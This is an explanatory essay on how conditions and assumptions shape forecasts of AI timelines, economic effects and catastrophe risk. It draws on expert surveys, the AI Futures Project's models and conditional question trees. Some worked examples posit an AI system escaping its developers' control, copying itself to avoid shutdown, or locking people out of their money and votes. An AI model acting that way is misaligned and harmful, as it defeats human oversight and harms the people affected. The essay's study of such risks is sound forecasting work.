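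Removing the assumption moves each forecaster's median by a different amount. If there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that delays the automated coder until well into the 2030s, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030, so his median would move to around mid-2028. Halstead's would move from January 2029 to the second half of 2030, about twice as large a shift, because his probability builds up more slowly.

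The August forecasts combined three ways of estimating when coding would be fully automated: time horizons, company revenue, and "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In a simple version of the uplift estimate, Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 and guessed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. He thought an uplift of 20 would correspond to an automated coder. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. His final median was earlier, partly because the full model includes AI accelerating its own development.

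METR judged that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues responded in their November update by converting this new estimate into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI and applying several methods to it.

Extrapolating the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, gave a forecast of July or September 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. The forecast was late 2027 when based on the trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated, and mid-2028 when based on the trend in staff members' own reports of how much AI helps them. A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson gave a date in 2027, but only if AI can keep accelerating its own progress through better software alone.

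The earliest date came from filtering the group's existing model. The group kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, and the median date among those was February 2027. Before METR's estimate, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had put less than a 4% chance on a speed-up that large. The February date is therefore conditional on METR's estimate, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true overall acceleration were anywhere between 1.3 and 3. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May made the date later.

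A condition of this kind needs different treatment from a condition about politics. Forecasters can reasonably leave others to judge whether governments will intervene, but they must judge for themselves whether their own evidence is right, because readers rely on them for that. The group's final forecast, that a superhuman AI researcher will "likely" arrive in 2027, draws on the slower methods as well as the filtered model, so it depends less on METR's exact number.

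In the next sentence, the authors give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They presumably still assume the condition, though they don't repeat it. A reader who sees a 20% chance of a slowdown in 2027, and who thinks a slowdown would rule out such AI before 2028, should lower the range to 28% to 52%.

### The survey of AI authors

The largest survey of AI researchers states one of its conditions in the question itself. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. The paper appeared in a journal in October 2025, but respondents answered in October 2023, before most of the progress that the AI Futures Project was reacting to.

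"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" reports a survey of AI researchers on when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. The abstract includes the condition in the same sentence as these dates, which begins "If science continues undisrupted".

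Others have been less careful to state the condition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND drafted mostly by language models under human direction, omits it when giving the 2047 median in its summary. The AI Futures Project also omitted it in December 2025, when it wrote that the survey had produced a median of 2047 or 2116 "depending on the definition".

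The 2116 date comes from a second question, about when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates ought to be close together, but they are 69 years apart. Both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", so Sarma and colleagues misread the second when they explain the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Some respondents may still have ignored the instruction.

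Only the first question told people to assume that science would continue undisrupted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a preprint, notes that the gap could conceivably reflect an expectation of major disruption. If it did, the second date would be roughly the unconditional version of the first, and the survey would have measured the effect of possible disruption, which most timelines leave out.

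Disruption alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two forecasts. The combined forecast for full automation was 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, which implies about 15% to 20% by 2047, compared with 50% for machine intelligence. For disruption to account for that difference, researchers would have to see a 60% to 70% chance of some event setting science back enough to prevent machine intelligence by 2047, and few people are that pessimistic.

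The survey's dates also depend on how the question was asked. The researchers asked some people for the probability of machine intelligence by certain years, and others for the years in which it would reach certain probabilities. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years and the second group's after 17, although both groups made the same assumption about science. If a change of format can double the estimated wait, there is no reason to attribute a longer gap to one clause in the instructions, especially when the second question also followed a series of questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon.

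The survey therefore can't show when researchers expect machine intelligence once possible disruptions are taken into account, or how likely they think a disruption is. We also can't be certain which events they were excluding. A nuclear war or a severe pandemic would plainly count as a major negative disruption of scientific activity, but a treaty limiting the size of AI systems might not, since other science would continue and some respondents might not consider the treaty negative. Two researchers who gave the same date could therefore have made opposite assumptions about regulation.

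The word "feasible" adds another condition. For the survey's questions about 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, Grace and colleagues defined a task as feasible if a well-resourced laboratory could do it within a year "if they chose to". Under this definition, a law would delay feasibility if it stopped the research needed to get within a year of a finished system, but not if it only stopped companies from releasing one.

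### Investment in compute projections

Compute-based projections estimate how much computing power a given level of AI needs and when developers will have it. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" based the requirement on what it would take to train a human brain. Its median estimate for transformative AI was 2050, without accounting for outside events. Later models added the effect of AI automating AI research. One of these, GATE, from the research group Epoch AI, predicts AGI in 2034 at its median settings, according to the AI Futures Project's review of the models.

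Any such date depends on continued spending on computing power. Tom Davidson's model, a close relative of GATE, gave a date of 2040 when he built it. With updated figures, it gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, because computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected. The original result, read as a forecast of what would happen "if investment continues", would have been about a decade too late, even though investment did continue. That phrase covers a wide range of growth rates, and the date depends on which one the modeller chose.

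The AI Futures Project's revisions give a better idea of how much investment alone matters. In May 2025, new assumptions about the growth of computing power added two months to the median of Lifland's second model, and new assumptions about staff added four months. Neither changed the median of the first model, which gave an earlier date. In the December model, slower growth in computing power and staff together added about a year, out of a total change of about five years.

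These are the effects of fairly small changes in growth rates. A financial crash that stopped the construction of new data centres would have a larger effect, though it probably wouldn't stop progress altogether. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how much slower the past decade's progress would have been with half as much of various inputs. The respondents thought that computing costs mattered most, but that funding, data, researchers' effort and better algorithms had all contributed substantially.

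Outdated investment assumptions can also make a forecast too cautious. Halstead noted in August 2026 that the group had not updated its projections of computing power and staff since the previous December. He now expected companies to spend more, so the August model was too cautious to that extent, and this was one of the factors he considered when adjusting it.

The assumption that growth will continue is especially clear in extrapolations of revenue. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project put the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing by a factor of 4.1 annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. If revenue only doubled every year, which would still be extraordinary, it would take until early 2038. The AI Futures Project gave the method some weight but acknowledged that growth in every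 fast-growing technology sector so far has levelled off.

They also offered the rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. By that standard, a forecast for 2050 assumes far more about continued investment than a forecast for 2028, which assumes little. Modellers could help by publishing a date for each of several spending paths. Sarma and colleagues similarly urge forecasters to ask how timelines would change under different investment and diplomatic scenarios.

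### Risk estimates

An estimate of the risk from AI can be unconditional, or it can be conditional on advanced AI arriving, on it arriving by a particular date, or on people making no further effort to prevent harm. The same person can therefore honestly give very different numbers. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of advanced AI by 2040 at 60%. If it arrives by then, the forecaster thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 20% with no more safety work than today and 8% with a serious effort, and gives each level of effort a 50% chance. The risk is then 14% if AI arrives by 2040, and the chance that AI both arrives by 2040 and causes a catastrophe is 8.4%. The overall risk is higher than 8.4% if AI that arrives later might also cause a catastrophe.

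Newspapers and podcasts tend to report all of these estimates as a person's "probability of doom". Two people quoted at 20% and 8% could hold identical views if, for example, the 20% assumes that advanced AI is built and the 8% does not.

LEAP's unconditional forecast of major AI-driven harm accounts for the chance that AI progress stalls and the chance that safety measures work. The estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* does too, and one of its steps is the chance that anyone will be able to build the dangerous kind of AI.

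By contrast, in the AI Futures Project's November update, Lifland and colleagues warn about where the present course leads and ask for a pause to change it. They wrote that companies are "not on track to align" a superhuman AI researcher, that is, to make sure it has the goals they intend, and that letting a misaligned one improve itself would be extremely dangerous. Someone who expects the pause to happen can agree with the whole warning and still think the overall risk is low. The passage gives no probabilities from which readers could calculate that risk.

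Grace and colleagues asked about risk in four ways, so their survey can help test how much such conditions affect people's estimates. In one question, they asked people to assume that high-level machine intelligence "will at some point exist" and to divide 100% probability among possible long-run outcomes for humanity. The median answer for extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, was 5%, and the mean was 9%.

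The 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome assumes that machine intelligence arrives, but does not specify when. A reader might multiply it by the survey's 50% chance of arrival by 2047 to estimate a 2.5% chance that machine intelligence arrives by then and turns out extremely badly. That estimate is still conditional because the 50% assumes that science continues undisrupted, an assumption that was not part of the risk question.

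The other three questions were about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and each went to a different random group. People asked about the risk from "future AI advances", with no further condition, gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Those asked about the same risk within the next 100 years gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. The deadline made little difference, perhaps because respondents expected most of the danger this century or paid little attention to the deadline.

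The last group estimated the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing such an outcome. Their median was 10% and their mean was 19.4%. This is odd, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so its probability should be lower than the probability for AI advances in general. Naming a mechanism may have made the outcome easier to imagine, or some respondents may have estimated how likely a catastrophe would be if humans could not control advanced AI. The wording allows both a conditional and an unconditional reading, so nobody can tell which one the 10% reflects.

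The unconditional mean of 16.2% is also well above the 9% from the question that assumed machine intelligence would exist. That assumption should raise the estimate, if it has any effect. Dividing 100% among several outcomes probably lowered the answers to the conditional question, and some respondents may not have taken "extremely bad" to mean the same as extinction or disempowerment. Whatever the cause, the format had a larger effect than the condition, so we can't compare the two numbers to infer how likely respondents thought machine intelligence was.

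None of the four questions mentioned safety work. When Grace and colleagues asked about it separately, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it had. Those respondents might have estimated the risk assuming that society would do so, or assuming that it would not. The survey did not specify which to assume, though this could easily be the most important condition for this group.

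Dates and risks also affect each other. The survey respondents whose median risk estimate was 5% belonged to a group whose combined forecast put machine intelligence in 2047, more than two decades away. Many of them would presumably give a higher number if they assumed it would arrive in 2027 or 2028, because that would leave far less time to learn how to control it. Combining the survey's risk estimate with the AI Futures Project's dates therefore applies the 5% to a situation that most respondents did not have in mind.

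## Surveys that ask the same question under different conditions

Grace and colleagues asked about the risk from AI with and without the condition that machine intelligence will exist. But they also changed the format of the question, so nobody can tell how much the condition mattered. A better design changes only the condition. Each person forecasts the same quantity unconditionally and under each of several scenarios, and also gives the probability of each scenario.

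The extra answers reveal disagreements that don't show up in a single forecast. Suppose two economists both forecast growth of 2.5% a year. The first gives rapid AI progress a 10% chance and expects growth of 7% with it and 2% without it. The second gives it a 50% chance and expects 3% with it and 2% without it. Their unconditional forecasts match, but they disagree about how likely rapid progress is and how much it would raise growth. If both raise the chance of rapid progress by ten percentage points after a new model is released, the first will raise the growth forecast by 0.5 percentage points and the second by only 0.1.

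Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used this design to ask about the US economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (staff of AI companies and policy researchers), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took about eight hours. Economists and AI experts were paid $100 an hour, but only 147 of the 4,866 invited completed it, and the researchers excluded 26 of those because they did not fit the intended groups. The remaining economists were less experienced and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to experienced economists and to North American ones. This weighting can't correct for differences in interest, and people willing to spend a working day on AI forecasts may take AI more seriously than colleagues who ignored the invitation.

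### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

The three scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as professionals who do the work and costs no more than their salary for the same time.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student | Rapid advances from automated laboratories, but no revolutions | Years of work done in days, weeks or months |
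| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take an experienced person 8 hours | Almost all those of up to 5 days | No human freelancer outperforms AI |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a mainstream publisher would release after normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, more slowly than most people | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Also fix the plumbing, in any home in the world |
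| **Economists' average probability** | **38.6%** | **47.4%** | **14.0%** |

Economists disagreed most about slow progress. A quarter of them gave it a chance of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. On average, superforecasters put the chance of rapid progress at 12.6% and the public put it at 18.1%.

The survey then asked about economic outcomes, including growth in gross domestic product (GDP) and labour force participation, which is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one.

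| Economists' median forecast | Unconditional | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 61.0% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |

The unconditional column obscures how much economists expect AI progress to affect growth. The median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year both now and in the 2040s, close to the 2.4% a year of the five years before the survey. But economists also gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress, and their forecasts for 2045 to 2049 differ by 1.5 percentage points between the slow and rapid scenarios. The economy of 2050 would be about 25% larger on the rapid path than on the unconditional path.

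Even so, the growth forecasts in the rapid column are modest for a world in which no freelance programmer can compete with AI. Under rapid progress, AI experts expected growth of 5.3% a year in the late 2040s, and superforecasters expected 4.0%. No group came near the 30% a year that some writers on AI have discussed. In their written explanations, economists pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of chips and energy.

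The economists' median forecast for labor force participation in 2050 is 4.2 percentage points lower under rapid AI progress than under slow progress. Karger and colleagues calculate from this that rapid progress would eliminate about 10 million jobs, but they warn that the two scenarios may differ in more than AI progress. They also pooled the economists' full ranges, which include much more extreme outcomes than the medians, and found about a 15% chance that participation would fall from 62% today to below 45% by 2050 if progress is rapid.

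### Checking the answers against one another

The three scenarios are meant to cover every possibility, so the unconditional forecast should be roughly the average of the conditional ones, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities. Using the figures in the two tables, the weighted average for participation in 2050 is 38.6% × 59.2 + 47.4% × 57.0 + 14.0% × 55.0 = 57.6%. The economists' unconditional forecast was 58.3%. For growth in the late 2040s, the weighted average is 2.6% and the unconditional forecast is 2.5%. For the two earlier forecasts, the figures differ by 0.2 points or less.

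Those are close matches, and there is no reason to expect exact ones. The rule about weighted averages applies to means, but the survey asked for medians, and the tables combine the medians of a whole group. For any one person, though, the unconditional median must always fall within the range of the conditional medians.

The AI experts' answers are less consistent. For the late 2040s, their median growth forecasts were 2.6% under slow progress, 4.0% under moderate progress and 5.3% under rapid progress, but their unconditional median was 3.0%. Those forecasts could average 3.0% only if slow progress had a probability above 70%, and the experts' median probability for it was 30%. Weighting the forecasts by their median probabilities, scaled to add up to 100%, gives about 3.8%. Combining medians may explain part of the gap, because some AI experts gave very high forecasts. But a separate group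 of 126 AI experts shows the same pattern in LEAP's February 2026 wave, which included a short version of the survey. Many AI experts may have given an unconditional forecast close to the historical rate, which the survey displayed on a chart, without working out what their scenario forecasts implied, in which case the 3.0% understates the growth they expect.

Karger and colleagues ran seven checks on individual answers. Besides the two rules above, they looked for forecasts that did not rise or fall steadily from slow to rapid progress, effects opposite to those most people expected, changes of direction between 2030 and 2050, implausible values, and shares of the workforce that added up to more than 100%. Several of these patterns can reflect reasonable opinions, so the researchers wrote to the experts and superforecasters concerned, but not to the public, and let them decide whether to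 revise.

The researchers then removed the answers that still broke the rule about the highest and lowest forecasts. For growth to 2030, this excluded 3 of 69 economists but 106 of the 401 members of the public. Removing these answers changed the results little. For example, the economists' growth forecast for 2025 to 2029 under rapid progress fell from 3.5% to 3.3%.

The check on weighted averages was much weaker. According to the paper, it flagged an answer only if the weighted average differed from the unconditional forecast by more than five times that forecast. Someone who forecast 2.5% growth would have passed unless the scenarios implied more than 15%, and nobody could have failed on labour force participation. The factor of five may be a misprint. If it is correct, the check would have missed a gap like the AI experts'.

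A person's ranges can also be incoherent even when their medians are consistent. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 30% chance and thinks growth in that case has a 50% chance of exceeding 8%. The overall chance of growth above 8% is then at least 15%, so they can't consistently put the overall chance of growth above 4% at 10%. In a later part of the analysis, the researchers had to discard roughly a tenth of the economists' answers for problems of this kind and, on some questions, about 40% of the public's. Some of these failures may come from the curves the researchers fitted to the answers.

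### Disagreement about AI or about economics

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues could test this because they had asked about the speed of AI progress and its effects separately, whereas a single growth forecast combines the two. They fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers, pooled the distributions, and used the law of total variance twice, once to split the variance by scenario and once to split it by person.

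| Share of total variance in economists' forecasts | GDP growth, 2025–2029 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals' uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Individuals' uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

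Disagreement about AI's effects is far larger than disagreement about its pace, which is the opposite of Cunningham's claim. The method can also produce the reverse result, as an invented example in the paper shows. One forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% with it and 2% without it. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% and 2.4%. Disagreement about how likely rapid progress is then accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement about its effects for 3%. Real economists expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth, so even large differences over its likelihood barely change their overall forecasts.

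Splitting the economists into groups shows the same pattern. Those who thought rapid progress relatively likely forecast 2.6% growth to 2030, and the others 2.2%. The difference is much larger between economists who expect growth of at least 5% under rapid progress and those who expect less. If progress is rapid, the high-growth group expects 46.6% of people to be in the labour force in 2050, and the other group expects 58.0%. Among superforecasters the figures are 30% and 59%, though only ten of them were in the high-growth group. Even if they all knew that AI progress would be rapid, these groups would still disagree about whether most people will be in the labour force.

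One weakness is that the researchers had full ranges only for the unconditional and rapid cases, so they had to treat slow and moderate progress as a single scenario. Their method therefore counts disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate, where economists differed most, as disagreement about economics. This probably has little effect, because the median growth forecasts to 2030 under the two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart. If economists' probabilities of slow progress have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the misclassified disagreement accounts for about 1.5% of the variance, a small part of the 16.1%.

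The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, which is a more serious problem. One respondent may picture AI that just fits the description, while another pictures superintelligence. The method would then count the difference between their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics, when it is actually about AI. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because most respondents who departed from the description did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. They also concede that their sample may leave out people with the most extreme expectations. The result is good evidence about why economists disagree with one another, but weaker evidence about why they disagree with the AI Futures Project, whose members expect AI far beyond the rapid scenario.

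LEAP's February wave offers a rough test with different people. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, double the figure in the original survey. The median growth forecast for 2025 to 2029 was still 2.5%, but the forecast for the late 2040s was half a point higher, at 3.0%. The forecasts under each scenario were also about half a point higher, so the greater chance of rapid progress explains only a small part of the increase.

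More than 80% of the variance in the growth forecasts to 2030 comes from individuals' own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found a more even split in LEAP's early waves, where uncertainty and disagreement each made up about half. The questions in those waves were mainly about AI's abilities and adoption, so experts may disagree more about AI than about GDP, which has a long and fairly steady record.

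### The risk of catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

LEAP's ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. In it, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability, under the slow and rapid scenarios, that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
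|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The institute summarized this as a "roughly 5x" increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100 but not for 2030. The 2030 ratio is also the least reliable. Few people can tell a probability of 0.08% from one of 0.2%, and replacing the first with the second would lower the ratio to five.

Both columns give conditional estimates of the risk from AI. The 10% applies only if progress is rapid, which most panellists think unlikely, and the 2% applies only if it is slow. An overall estimate would also need a figure for moderate progress, which the panel considers the most likely scenario, but the institute's summary of the wave doesn't include that figure.

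Readers can still work out rough limits on the overall risk. In LEAP's February wave, the median expert's probabilities were close to 25% for slow progress, 55% for moderate and 20% for rapid, after scaling. If the risk under moderate progress is between the risks under slow and rapid progress, the overall risk is between 3.6% and 8% by 2100. The lower limit assumes that moderate progress is as dangerous as slow progress, and the upper limit assumes that it is as dangerous as rapid progress. The same calculation gives 1.8% to 4% by 2050. These ranges are approximate because they combine medians from two different waves, but they are enough to show that quoting the 10% as "what experts think" overstates the risk experts see and quoting the 2% understates it.

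The scenarios also describe AI only as it stands at the end of 2030. Progress could be slow until then and rapid in the 2030s, so the 2% risk by 2100 presumably includes some risk from AI that arrives later. It is not an estimate of the risk in a world where AI remains a mere assistant.

The institute also asked about catastrophes of the same size from any cause. Under rapid progress, the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 15%, compared with 10% for AI alone. The institute calculated the share of total risk that each panellist attributed to AI and then took the median, which avoids the problem of combining group medians. The median share among experts was about two-thirds under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

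A forecast that assumes rapid progress can still allow for government action. Some panellists gave low probabilities of catastrophe because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws first. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

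A company barred from releasing a model could still use it internally and train its successor, so restricting a release is not the same as slowing development. Still, forecasters who assume no slowdown are setting aside a kind of government action that this panel considers quite likely. The wording of the question matters too. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but the Forecasting Research Institute did not count this because the models were already on the market.

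### What the scenario probabilities measure

All of these calculations depend on the scenarios and their probabilities, and readers have criticized both. Soon after LEAP's first results came out, a critic on an online forum objected that even the slow scenario includes robots that load dishwashers, songs as good as a major record label's, and AI that can plan and book a family's week-long holiday. The critic thought this was close to AGI and left people who expected less progress with no scenario to choose.

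One of the survey's authors replied that respondents were asked which scenario matches best, so "slow" also covers worlds with less progress than it describes. The author added that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already come true. This resolves the complaint about missing options, but placing so much progress at the bottom of the scale may still have led people to expect more progress. Because the slow scenario covers everything from stagnation to a very capable assistant, it is not a baseline without AI progress, and the gap between the slow and rapid columns probably understates the difference between no further progress and rapid progress.

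By late 2026 the software part of the slow scenario no longer looked demanding. It requires AI to handle about half of freelance jobs that take eight hours, and public models had already reached 27 hours in METR's tests. However, freelance work is messier than METR's tasks, and the tests don't cover physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

The other dispute was about LEAP's first wave, in which the institute reported expected vote shares as probabilities. The two can differ widely. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate might expect 60% of the panel to choose that scenario and 20% to choose each of the others. That forecaster would correctly answer "20%" for rapid progress while giving it no chance. Expected vote shares will usually make unlikely scenarios look likelier than people think they are.

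In that wave, the average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The institute's corrected report describes the 23% as the share of panellists expected to choose the rapid scenario. The institute maintained that its major findings were unaffected, which is reasonable for most of LEAP's questions because they don't involve the scenarios, but the 23% is unsuitable as a weight in the law of total probability. titotal recommended asking people directly how likely each kind of progress is, and adding separate questions that can be scored. The institute had used a panel because no official statistic can be used to determine whether progress was "rapid".

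Karger and colleagues asked instead for the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. A forecaster who is certain of moderate progress would now answer close to 0% for rapid. The question still concerns a panel's verdict, but a large panel of experts should seldom get the overall picture wrong. However, the survey also showed respondents an earlier panel's average expected vote shares, which were not probabilities and were 29.8% for slow progress, 47.9% for moderate and 22.3% for rapid. The economists' average probability for moderate progress was almost the same, at 47.4%. That may be a coincidence, since their other two averages differ from the earlier panel's by more than eight points, but people's estimates tend to drift towards a number they have just seen.

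## Conditional question trees

Karger and colleagues chose their three scenarios before asking for forecasts. Economists could say how likely rapid progress was, but they could not name another condition, such as a war or a new law, that they considered more important. In a conditional question tree, the experts choose the conditions. The researcher fixes only the final outcome and asks each expert which earlier events would most change their forecast of it.

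The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, in a project that ran from May 2022 to October 2023. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the project.

### How to build a tree

The final question needs exact wording. In this project, it was whether AI would cause the world's population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. An interviewer asked each expert for the probability and insisted that it be unconditional. McCaslin and colleagues advise interviewers not to accept a probability that holds only "if we do nothing". Experts give every later answer as a change from this first number, so a hidden condition in it would affect the whole tree.

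The expert then thought of events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, usually 2030, and that would raise the forecast a lot. The expert chose the best of them and said what the forecast would become if it happened. The interviewer repeated this for two later dates, by default 2050 and 2070, to produce a sequence of increasingly strong warning signs. All this took about an hour. The institute offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

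Experts' suggestions are usually too vague to forecast. One expert worried that AI would lock many people out of some important part of life and that society would respond badly. The institute's question writers turned this into a list of thresholds for 2030, such as AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for a year, or keeping at least 5% of its voting-age citizens out of a national election.

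Other forecasters then give two numbers for each indicator question: the chance of the event, and the chance of the final outcome if the event happens. Researchers can also ask for the chance of the outcome if the event does not happen, or they can calculate it by rearranging the law of total probability:

P(U|not C) = [P(U) − P(U|C) × P(C)] / P(not C)

A forecaster might give the final outcome (U) a 2% chance overall and the event in the indicator question (C) a 10% chance. If the forecaster gives U an 8% chance if C happens, then the chance of U without C is about 1.3%.

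The calculation fails if the answers are incoherent, with P(U|C) × P(C) larger than P(U). The forecasters in the project often gave such answers at first, so the survey checked for them and prompted people to revise.

### A small tree

Suppose a forecaster uses two indicator questions to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The first is whether an AI system will escape its developers' control by 2030, which the forecaster gives a 20% chance. The second is whether an AI accident will kill more than a million people by 2050, which the forecaster gives a 30% chance if a system has escaped and a 10% chance if none has. The tree has four paths, and the forecaster estimates the chance of catastrophe at the end of each.

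| Escape by 2030 | Accident by 2050 | Chance of this path | Chance of catastrophe on this path | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 20% × 30% = 6% | 20% | 1.20% |
| Yes | No | 20% × 70% = 14% | 5% | 0.70% |
| No | Yes | 80% × 10% = 8% | 10% | 0.80% |
| No | No | 80% × 90% = 72% | 1% | 0.72% |
| **All paths** | | **100%** | | **3.42%** |

The forecast is 3.42%. About a fifth of it comes from the path where neither event happens, which multiplying a single chain of steps would leave out. A forecaster whose first gut estimate was 2% would have to change either that estimate or something in the tree.

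The tree also gives the forecasts this person should hold in 2030. If an AI system has escaped by then, the chance of catastrophe rises to 9.5%, and if none has, it falls to 1.9%.

Every extra yes-or-no question doubles the number of paths. When McCaslin and colleagues combined four indicator questions, they had to ask about 16 paths. Seven superforecasters completed the exercise. On average, they thought extinction would be 10.7 times as likely as in their overall forecast if all four events happened, and 0.3 times as likely if none did.

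### Value of information

Experts can suggest far more questions than anyone has time to forecast carefully, so researchers need a way to rank them. Value of information (VOI) is how much a forecaster expects the answer to a question to change the forecast of the final outcome. It is an average of the changes that would follow each answer, weighted by how likely each answer is:

VOI = P(C) × D(C) + P(not C) × D(not C)

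D(C) is the size of the change if the event happens. McCaslin and colleagues measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to express how much two probability distributions differ:

D(C) = P(U|C) × log[P(U|C) / P(U)] + P(not U|C) × log[P(not U|C) / P(not U)]

D(not C) has the same form, with "not C" in place of "C". If the event has no bearing on the outcome, the forecast is the same whether or not the event occurs, so the value of information is zero.

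The best possible question would settle the final outcome. Its value is −P(U) × log P(U) − P(not U) × log P(not U), which statisticians call the entropy of the outcome. Researchers can divide a question's value of information by this maximum to get a percentage, which lets them compare people who start from very different forecasts. Someone who puts extinction at 0.1% is nearly certain that it won't happen, so no question could have a high value for that person in absolute terms.

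Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the example of a forecaster called Alice, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her forecast will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, her forecast will fall to 15.7%. With logarithms to base 10, the calculation is:

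- D(C) = 0.28 × log(0.28/0.20) + 0.72 × log(0.72/0.80) = 0.0080
- D(not C) = 0.157 × log(0.157/0.20) + 0.843 × log(0.843/0.80) = 0.0027
- VOI = 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 = 0.0045
- Maximum = −0.20 × log 0.20 − 0.80 × log 0.80 = 0.217
- Percentage of maximum = 0.0045 / 0.217 = 2.1%

Although Alice's score is only 2.1%, the answer would move her forecast by 5.6 percentage points on average. The formula produces low scores for moderate changes. If both changes were twice as large, her score would be about four times as high.

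A question about a dramatic event can score low because the event is so unlikely. The project also included people who doubted AI would cause a catastrophe. Their median forecast was a 0.2% chance that AI would kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. If that happened, their median forecast of an existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. For someone with these views, the question scores only about 0.5% of the maximum, because the answer will almost certainly be no and their forecast of a catastrophe will barely change. If the same person gave the event a 5% chance, the question would score about 17% of the maximum.

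A question about a very unlikely event can still score high, but only if a large part of the final risk depends on that event. One superforecaster in the trees study gave a 0.5% chance that AI would lock many people out of their money, votes or other parts of life, but thought this would raise the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The question scored 25% of the maximum. Scenarios in which the event happens made up half of this person's total extinction risk of 0.1% (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%). In the example with the two deadly events, the equivalent share is less than 3%.

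### Were the experts' questions better?

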